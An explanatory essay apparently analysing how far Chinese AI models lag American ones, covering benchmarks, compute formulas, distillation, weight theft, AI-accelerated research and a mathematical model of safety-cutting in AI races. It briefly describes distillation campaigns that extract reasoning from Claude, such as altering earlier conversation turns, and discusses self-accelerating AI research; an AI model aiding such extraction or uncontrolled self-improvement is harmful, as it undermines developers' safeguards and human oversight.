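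An 18-point gap can be converted into months only roughly. If the top American score had been rising at its recent pace of seven points in six weeks, it would have been at M4's level about three and a half months ago. At half that pace, it would have been there seven months ago. The same calculation is useless for predicting how long Chinese models will take to gain 18 points. At one point every six weeks, they would need more than two years, yet M4 scored 28 points more than MiniMax's previous model, M3.

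The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese government institute, reached a similar ranking. It ran 132 evaluations of more than 30 models and agents and put Claude Fable 5.2 first, with MiniMax's M4 the only Chinese model in the top ten, according to 每经网's *中国信通院全球大模型测试结果公布 MiniMax M4是前10中唯一的国产大模型* (2026). Ryan Lee, who runs developer relations at MiniMax, said the next version would narrow the gap with Claude Opus 5.5 but wouldn't promise that it would win.

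### Why the measurements disagree

This is partly because developers can prepare for public tests. They can train a model on similar problems, or the questions can end up in its training data by accident. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to public ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On the private PortBench, they scored 42% and 61%, a much larger gap in proportion.

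Secrecy can't explain everything, though, because Chinese models also trail badly on ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, which are public. The mathematics tests show no gap because nearly every recent model gets nearly everything right. Difficulty may therefore matter as much as secrecy, and CAISI's nine benchmarks are too few to separate their effects.

The size of the gap also depends on which skills are tested. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work with tools, and none tested hacking, biology or very long texts. K3 was among the best models at building web pages and speeding up code for AI chips, but it was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

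Chinese observers describe a similar split. *别再问追没追上* (王零壹, 2026), an essay based mainly on user reports, concluded in June that Chinese models were close to American ones, or ahead, in Chinese conversation, reading documents and making short videos. It said they lost information and made errors more often in programming tasks that last for hours. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the institute that ranked M4, told China Daily that Chinese models were now broadly comparable in basic abilities but still weak in demanding reasoning and tool use.

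DeepSeek V4.1 Flash compared very differently with OpenAI's models on two tests. *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026) reports that in September it narrowly beat GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test. In October, it scored 13% on an Artificial Analysis test in which models carry out research on their own, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. GPT-6 Astra was a newer rival, but the different task probably also contributed to the gap. Four long tasks of this kind make up 55% of Artificial Analysis's new index, and tests with private questions or answers make up 60%, up from 45%.

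Such changes make it risky to compare scores over time. Kimi K2.6 had 54 points in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published on April 30, and trailed the leader by six. By June 16 Artificial Analysis (2026) had changed the index, and K2.6 had 43. MiniMax M3's score has fallen from 44 then to 19 now. So we can't conclude from Huxiu's figure of a four-point gap in January that the gap has more than quadrupled since. The growth from 12 points to 18 is better evidence of a widening gap, because both figures come from version 5 of the index.

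### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek, published in 2025, showed that "American AI dominates". But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. It also publishes findings that don't flatter American companies. It found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out.

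A more serious problem is that outsiders can't check PortBench, which produces some of the largest gaps. As of May, CAISI had not published a detailed description of it. Any private test has this weakness, but publishing the tasks would let developers train on them. Outsiders can still download the Chinese models and repeat the public tests, which also show a large gap in hacking.

The result also depends on how CAISI weights the subjects. It gives each one equal weight, so in April hacking counted for a fifth of the total. That fifth was based on one benchmark, and CAISI had estimated V4 Pro's score on it from a sample of the tasks. Someone who cares mostly about science and mathematics would give those subjects more weight and find a much shorter lag. But equal weights are simple, and CAISI could not have adjusted them to suit the outcome.

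CAISI also ran every model with the same basic software for using tools and the same limits on text. These equal conditions make the comparison fair in one sense, but the results may understate the best performance of a model that needs more text to reach an answer, or one whose developer has built better software for it.

### Models nobody outside has tested

Companies use their models before they release them. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese ones do, release dates make the lag look too short:

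true lag = lag between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

If the public lag is five months, and American companies release their models after a delay of six weeks and Chinese companies after two, the true lag would be about six months. scaling01 thinks longer safety testing at American companies could add about a month. Chinese companies also have unreleased models. MiniMax was already working on M4's successor the week M4 came out.

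A secret American model far above the Chinese level changes only the forward-looking gap, because it doesn't affect when American companies first reached the level Chinese models have now. So Mythos Preview raised the level China had to reach but didn't change scaling01's backward-looking figure for K3. An unreleased Chinese model that beats K3 or M4 would shorten both gaps.

### The lag since 2023

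The lag is shorter than at its peak in the spring of 2024, but it has not shrunk steadily. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's AI industry institute, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind afterwards. Epoch AI's record shows a much smaller change, since the longest gap was 14 months and the average was seven.

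The lag seems to have shortened in 2026 until the summer. CAISI estimated it at eight months for V4 Pro and later six for GLM-5.2, and scaling01 estimated about five for K3, though the tests and methods differed. The American releases in November then widened the gap again, reversing at least some of the earlier narrowing.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag stays the same length. scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a six-month lead means American models can handle tasks nearly three times as long as Chinese models can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks eight times as long.

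## Why is the lag only months, and would it last?

AI improves so fast that even a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips is less than a year behind, and Chinese companies shorten the delay further by learning from American ones. The lag will probably still be a matter of months when somebody builds the first country of geniuses. But AI now speeds up AI research, so a month's lead is a bigger advantage than it used to be, and American companies have become more secretive about their methods.

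### A simple model of the lag

A model's ability depends roughly on its *effective compute*, which is the computing power that went into training it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose that in both countries computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for any given ability to a sixth. Effective compute then grows 2.5 × 6 = 15-fold a year. A follower with the same methods but a tenth of the computing power trails by the time it takes effective compute to grow tenfold:

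lag in years = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

ln 10 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months

ln 25 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 1.19 years, or about 14 months

Doubling the compute gap adds only about three months to the lag, whether the gap goes from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. Export controls therefore lengthen the lag by less than the ratios of computing power suggest. In 2027, Rhodium Group's two policies would give America either a 12-fold or a 7-fold lead in compute, a difference of about two and a half months by this formula.

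The sixfold improvement in methods comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale of ability. Meta had trained each generation of its LLaMA models in several sizes by the same method, so comparing the sizes showed how much ability extra compute buys. Ho and colleagues credited the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods:

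ability = 0.168 × ln(training compute) + quality of methods

Quality rose by 0.297 a year, equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6. The result depends heavily on the choice of LLaMA models. LLaMA 2 gave a fourfold improvement and LLaMA 3.1 a 20-fold one, and the full range ran from no improvement to 50-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table gives the lag in months for several rates of improvement, with computing power growing 2.5-fold in every case.

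| Compute gap | Methods improve 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 20-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 16 | 17 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| 25 | 19 | 14 | 10 | 8 |

The formula assumes that the compute gap stays constant, that both sides get new methods at the same time, and that each puts the same share of its chips into its largest training run. It also assumes that a new method helps small training runs as much as large ones, which is doubtful. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a decade of better methods may have reduced the compute needed by only 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000-fold. If so, a follower with fewer chips also gains less from the same methods. The effect is probably small here, because Chinese and American training runs differ by only about a factor of ten.

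### Why the measured lag is shorter

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has a 16-fold advantage over China in training compute. That should put Chinese models about twelve months behind, but most measurements in 2026 showed a lag of four to eight months.

The lag is short partly because the two countries' training runs differ less in size than their stocks of chips. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming that Moonshot trained it on as much text as Meituan used for LongCat. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10²⁶, so those runs differ by about fourfold at most, and the formula gives a lag of no more than six months. That fits the measurements well, but the fit may be partly coincidence. Cunningham's figure leaves out reinforcement learning, which Anthropic's includes, and Anthropic's strongest models may have taken more than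 10²⁶. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶, Nesov's trial figure, the gap would be about 12-fold and the lag eleven months.

Some progress also requires little compute. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, released on July 31, had the same size and design as the preview from April, and Cunningham attributes its gains to additional training after the main run. It scored 154.4 on Epoch AI's index, five points above April's much larger V4 Pro. The best models gain about 14 points a year, so five points equals more than four months of progress at that rate.

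Differences between companies are harder to explain. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on research computing as MiniMax, which now has the strongest Chinese model. A gap that large should put MiniMax about 16 months behind. MiniMax has grown since, and some of its apparent progress may come from preparing for public tests. But a company so much smaller could hardly stay this close if it had to discover everything itself.

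A LessWrong analysis, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, tries to measure this advantage. For each level of ability on Artificial Analysis's index, it tracks how the least compute any developer needed to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The requirement fell by a factor of 16 each year for the typical level, and by a factor of about 60 in a weighted average. These rates are higher than Ho and colleagues' sixfold because they include everything a follower can gain from arriving later, such as training on a better model's answers or knowing that something is possible.

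The data are messy. The computing power needed to train a model to one level of ability only halved in a year, while for another level it fell 30,000-fold. Newer models may look better than they are because their developers trained them for the tests. They also tend to use more computing power for each answer, which the analysis doesn't count. Its overall estimate is a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2-fold and 200-fold. A critic who doubted the method still expected about a 13-fold fall over the following year. At 20-fold, a follower with a tenth of the computing power trails by seven months instead of ten, which is close to the lag measured in tests.

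### Papers, people and open weights

The spread of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer, shows how quickly a follower can pick up a new idea. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, with few details of its training. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later. On Epoch AI's index, o1-preview scored 135.8 and R1 scored 139.7. DeepSeek's V3, the model R1 builds on, came out less than four weeks before R1 and scored 133.1. The new method therefore raised DeepSeek's score by more than six points, about a year's progress at the pace of models without it.

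DeepSeek published its recipe, so the next company, Chinese or American, could copy it faster still.

Researchers know things that never appear in papers, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run stable. A researcher who changes jobs can save the new employer months of trial and error. This probably helps American rivals more than Chinese companies, since it is easier for a researcher to change jobs within San Francisco than to move to China.

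Open-weight models help Chinese companies catch up with each other more than with the United States. Any of them can study DeepSeek's or Moonshot's weights, or use them as a starting point, but the leading American models are closed. OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025, but Chinese developers had little to learn from them because Alibaba had already released a stronger open-weight model. Epoch AI scored the larger OpenAI model at 140.7 and Alibaba's Qwen model at 144.8, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after its open-weight models and kept closed, scored 150. Chinese companies may also begin to share less with each other, since MiniMax has kept M4 closed.

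### Distillation

When a developer distils a stronger model into its own, the most useful outputs are the steps the stronger model took to reach an answer, because they show the weaker model how to solve similar problems. The developer can also ask the stronger model to grade the weaker model's attempts.

Distillation uses little data compared with ordinary training. If each of the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be 65 billion, or about 0.2% of the 35 trillion tokens used to train LongCat. Distillation on this scale helps with the later stages of training, which teach a model that already has broad knowledge to carry out long tasks, but it can't replace the main training run.

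American accusations have multiplied this year. In July, Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). On September 8, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models. Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven laboratories in China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, can see from its records that somebody collected answers, but not how much those answers improved another company's model.

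The formula gives a rough upper limit on how much time distillation saves a follower. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and found a sixfold yearly improvement, while the LessWrong estimate of 20-fold includes distillation and every other benefit of arriving late. With a tenfold compute gap, the two rates give lags of ten and seven months, so all these benefits together would save about three months, and distillation alone would save less. If the true rate with these benefits is 60-fold rather than 20-fold, the limit rises to nearly five months.

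Distillation also can't take a follower past the leader in the skills it copies, and it only works on models the follower can query. A laboratory can prevent distillation by keeping its best model for its own research, but it then gives up the revenue from selling access.

American companies have begun making distillation harder. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking" in October, which stops users from altering earlier parts of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning. Anthropic also separated its older models from its newer ones more strictly. By then, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that such blocks by Anthropic and OpenAI, together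 with the November rule on remote access to chips, are delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* predicts serious trouble for the whole Chinese AI industry.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. The lag grows between releases, so going from 6 months to 12 would add three months to Moonshot's average lag. The effect on China as a whole should be smaller. Losing all rented capacity would leave Chinese companies with about a third less computing power at the end of 2027, which adds less than two months to the lag in the formula.

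The crackdown probably doesn't explain why the American lead grew between October and December, because MiniMax and Moonshot probably collected most of the data for their newest models before it began. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic believes, the crackdown's effect should appear in the Chinese models of 2027.

### Stolen weights

A spy who copied a model's weights would save China the whole cost of training it. The weights of Kimi K3 would fit on one ordinary hard drive, and the largest American models may not be many times bigger.

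If China stole the weights of an American model, the lag would shrink to the time since the American company finished that model. The lag would then grow by a month every month, until China stole another model or trained a better one. Chinese developers could also improve the stolen model and use it to help with their research.

A thief might instead take the *training recipe*, the methods and settings that produced the model. The thief would still need chips to use it, but could use it for later models too. The theft would remove an American advantage in methods but not the advantage in computing power, so a country with a tenth of the chips would go back to being about ten months behind.

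Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the recipe, and perhaps the weights. They are forecasters rather than security specialists, and they make the point in passing. But their worry is reasonable, because China would have good reason to put enormous effort into stealing such a valuable model.

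If China stole an American model, it would have a country of geniuses almost at once, but a smaller one than the United States would have. Running a million copies of a model as demanding as today's best could take up most of the computing power that Chinese companies have for everything they do.

### What eight months is worth

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's *time horizon* is how long people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

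In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026 and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model eight months behind therefore has a horizon shorter by a factor of:

2^(8 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 4.7

The best American model can do a task that takes a person more than three working days, while a model eight months behind can do one that takes about six hours. Until 2024, the length of task that models could do doubled roughly every seven months, so an eight-month lag meant only a 2.2-fold difference.

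*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which sometimes come from only a few attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, so horizons should grow by a factor of between 4 and 5.5 in eight months. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. That matters less for comparing two countries, since an error in the human times would shift the horizons of both countries' models in the same direction.

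Horizons are a weaker guide to work that a computer can't check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research depends mainly on choosing good questions, a 4.7-fold lead in software tasks may bring a much smaller lead in discoveries.

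### When AI does the research

Amodei's argument that a temporary American lead could become lasting assumes a feedback loop, in which a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. There is now evidence of such a speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times is plausible. METR guesses that AI accounts for around 80% of the present speed-up. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Todd lists other reasons why a company might seem to speed up, such as catching up after a slow period or an unusually large one-off increase in training compute.

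Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping the researchers. Chips didn't start growing twice as fast, so better methods have to supply the whole increase. With the growth rates used earlier:

ln 2.5 + ln 6 ≈ 0.92 + 1.79 = 2.71 a year

2 × 2.71 = 5.42, and 5.42 − 0.92 = 4.50

4.50 ÷ 1.79 ≈ 2.5

Methods must therefore improve about 2.5 times as fast as before. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of chips for experiments has not grown any faster, research labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or roughly 4 to 9 times for Cotra's range of 2 to 3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the required increase in labour is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

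The effect on China depends on how quickly the speed-up spreads. Suppose that the follower starts with a tenth of the leader's effective compute, and the leader's progress then doubles, so that its effective compute grows 15², or 225-fold, in a year instead of 15-fold. By the end of that year:

| What happens | Gap in effective compute | Time since the leader was at the follower's level | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's level |
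|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 10-fold | 10 months | 10 months |
| Both speed up at once | 10-fold | 5 months | 5 months |
| The follower speeds up ten months later | 100-fold | 10 months | 10 months |
| Only the leader speeds up | 150-fold | 11 months | 22 months |

If the new methods leak immediately, faster progress halves the lag. If only the leader speeds up, the follower needs more than twice as long to catch up. But most published estimates measure the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and that grows by only a month.

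The third case seems the most natural starting point. Chinese models should become as useful for research as American ones were some months earlier, and Chinese companies will use them. The lag in months then stays the same while the difference in ability grows enormously. Such a lead lasts, but it doesn't stop China from building its own country of geniuses ten months later. To prevent that, the United States would have to use its lead to hold China back, or keep speeding up in a way that China can't repeat.

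### How far could the speed-up go?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very powerful AI, uses the term *software intelligence explosion* for AI progress that speeds itself up even without new chips. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Progress accelerates if doubling the total amount of research more than doubles the software's efficiency, because each doubling then comes sooner than the last. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows until more chips arrive.

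In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought divides the loop into three stages: how much research labour a better model provides, how much that labour adds to research when chips are limited, and how much the extra research improves the next model. METR's assessment made him much more optimistic about the first stage and slightly more optimistic about the other two. He now thinks full automation of AI research will come sooner, but he still considers an explosion far from certain. Even without one, he expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

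*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Its forecasters have changed their minds several times.

- In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate the explosion would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%.
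- In April Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI that can replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds that AI would be able to replace human AI researchers before 2029.
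- In November, after METR's assessment, all of them expected that to happen in 2027. They put the chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Under their own model, a speed-up as large as METR's had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They were right to revise their forecast, but it moved by more than a year in three months, mainly because of one report with much of its evidence missing, so it could easily change again.

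If they are right, the timing favours the United States. An explosion in 2027 would come when American companies have perhaps eleven times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and before China can make many chips of its own. One in the early 2030s would give China more time to build up its chip industry.

### Experiments need chips

The main objection to an intelligence explosion is that research needs experiments as well as ideas. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish, and those experiments need chips that are also in demand for other work. Kaplan wrote in December that better methods had contributed more than growing compute to recent progress at the frontier, but he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

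The shortage is not yet severe enough to stop the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Davidson agrees that this rules out the strictest version of the objection, in which extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. But he thinks chips could become a bottleneck later, particularly if the best new methods only work in ever larger training runs.

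People sometimes raise this objection to argue that no lead can run away. It does make an explosion less likely, but it also makes a lead in chips more valuable. Suppose that labour and experiments matter equally, and China has as many good researchers as the United States but an eighth of the chips:

research effort = √(labour × chips for experiments)

√(1 × 1/8) ≈ 0.35

China then does about a third as much research. Once AI does the work, the number of researchers depends on chips as well:

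√(1/8 × 1/8) = 0.125

China's effort falls to an eighth of the American effort, even though its people are as good as before. Automation would take away much of the benefit China gets from its many skilled engineers, who have so far partly made up for its shortage of chips. The real difference may be smaller, because American effort is split among several companies that keep secrets and repeat each other's experiments. Chinese companies publish more, so they avoid some of this duplication.

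### The case for convergence

Several things could help the follower keep up. The leader has to find new ideas, each of which takes more work than the last, while the follower only has to copy the ones that succeeded. As the leader speeds up, it also makes more discoveries that the follower could use. If progress eventually levels off, because of a limit on what AI can learn or on how many chips anyone can build, the follower will reach the same plateau some months later.

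AI also makes copying easier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark in which models reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later their scores were close to the maximum. A Chinese company can use such a model, even if it isn't the world's best, to test every promising paper within days of publication.

AI progress has sped up once before without leaving China behind. On Epoch AI's index, the best models without reasoning gained 6 points a year, while reasoning models have gained 14. Ho and colleagues also found that the pace of progress nearly doubled around April 2024. Chinese companies learned to build reasoning models within months, and their lag has mostly stayed well below its 2024 peak. This looks like a case of both sides speeding up almost at once.

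Competitors could work out the idea behind that speed-up from a product anyone could try, but the current one depends more on tools, data and methods that a company uses only internally. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If such information stays secret, Chinese companies will have to find more of the methods themselves, with fewer chips for experiments. The lag could then grow from months to a year or two. For the lag to become much longer than that, the American research lead would have to keep compounding for years without a leak, a theft or a Chinese breakthrough.

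## Are the two governments racing, and does a race make them less careful?

The American government openly seeks dominance in AI. The Chinese government talks mostly about using AI throughout the economy and doing without American chips, but several Chinese companies are pursuing the same kind of AI as Anthropic and OpenAI. A close race gives developers a reason to take fewer precautions, but it is harder to tell how much the race has reduced them. OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026 despite the competition, and China paid little attention to the safety of its models even when they were far behind American ones.

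### What the Chinese government says it wants

China's main AI policy is the "AI Plus" initiative, which its cabinet set out in August 2025 (State Council, 2025). The initiative covers six fields, including science, industry, consumer goods and government. Its numerical targets are for adoption, with smart devices and AI agents due to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets with models a year behind American ones.

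The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March, is slightly bolder. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute points out in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments, that the plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous one. In Euclera's English translation, one item in a long list is "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which need not be as capable as a person. Johanna Costigan, another contributor, prefers that reading and notes that the government's work report for 2026 doesn't mention the idea.

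Costigan considers this phrase the closest the plan comes to AGI, but a list of brain science projects includes building "a brain-inspired general intelligence system". The plan also promises feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which are more useful for training very large models than for bringing AI to small factories.

Xi Jinping's public statements have the same emphasis. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI development should be self-reliant and strongly oriented towards applications, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). By January 2026 he was calling AI an "epoch-making" transformation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). When he opened the World AI Conference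 in Shanghai in July, he called AI a new engine of economic growth, supported open-source development and said AI must always be "under human control" (Xi, *Full text*, 2026). He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", probably aiming at the American export controls.

The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing is prioritizing the wide use of AI rather than focusing exclusively on the frontier. The chips, clusters and power lines that China needs for AI Plus, its plan to spread the use of AI, would also serve a country of geniuses, so the government can keep that option open without announcing it.

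Some American analysts suspect that China is hiding more. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses, and warns that the United States might learn of major Chinese advances only a year or two later. This is possible, but China's silence about AGI is poor evidence of a secret programme, because a government without one would be silent too.

### What Chinese companies want

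Chinese companies are much more direct. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at the company's annual conference in September 2025 that AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and was only a step towards superintelligence, according to ChinaTalk (2025). He described three stages, which TechNode (2025) summarises as general intelligence, autonomous action and systems that improve themselves.

*DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has told investors it will put groundbreaking research ahead of short-term revenue. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also promised at least one group of investors that the company would pursue AGI and keep developing open-source models. A national AI investment fund backs DeepSeek, so some state money is supporting the pursuit of AGI even though government plans hardly mention it.

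In July a transcript of Liang's meeting with investors spread on the Chinese internet. DeepSeek has not confirmed it. In the translation by The Low Down (2026), Liang says the first purpose of each DeepSeek model is to help build the next one, which he considers the fastest route to AGI. American companies hope for the same feedback loop. He also says DeepSeek has to survive as a business, because the government won't give him "a single cent". If the transcript is genuine, DeepSeek is not a state project, although a state fund owns part of it.

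Many Chinese researchers do not expect China to win the race. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and several start-ups put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and pointed to China's success with electric cars.

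### What the United States says it wants

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Chorzempa, who quotes the phrase in DigiChina, finds China's five-year plan surprisingly similar. The Chinese plan aims to win the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition", and both governments want to speed up the development and use of AI. He sees the biggest difference in the role of the state. Washington mainly wants to remove regulations, while Beijing wants to organise and fund an industry that doesn't depend on American suppliers.

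American strategists are also more likely to think the race has a finishing line. CSIS describes a belief among planners that the first country to reach AGI will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". Company leaders encourage this view. Sam Altman of OpenAI called AGI "a near-term thing" in February 2026, and Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that by default the two countries would race to build powerful AI as fast as they could.

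The US government checks some models for danger. An executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating what the most advanced models can do in cybersecurity. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes this process as voluntary and incomplete, with several agencies competing to lead it. No single agency is clearly responsible for deciding whether a company may release a model.

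The two governments are racing, but they describe the race differently. Washington wants to reach advanced AI first, while Beijing says it cares more about using AI and not depending on Washington. For safety, these official aims may matter less than what the developers believe, because a developer will be tempted to cut corners if it thinks it would lose a lot by coming second.

### A model of a race

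*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this temptation mathematically. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then has probability *s* of working and probability 1 − *s* of causing a disaster.

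A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and one leads by *Δ*. The follower can win only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than *Δ*. Its chance of success is then at most *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. If the follower doesn't try to overtake, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and that success is worth 1 − *e* to the follower. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as:

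s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower to cut its own to overtake it, so it chooses *s* = *Δ* ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead to 0.6 reduces that chance to 40%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 instead has the same effect.

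The most surprising result is that the risk of disaster can be zero when neither of the two teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1. If a team that has been completely safe lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 2, or 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now has an extra 0.01 chance of disaster, an average loss of 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut corners, and the risk is zero.

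If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c* ÷ 2. Weak teams now take more risk because they know they are weak, and the chance of disaster rises to 33%. If both teams know both capabilities, they can also see when the race is close, and the average chance rises to 42%. The table gives the chance of disaster for these and some other cases.

| Teams | Highest capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
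|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A higher *µ* makes the race safer because skill then matters more than cutting corners. More teams usually make it more dangerous. The third row is an exception to the rule about information, because when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

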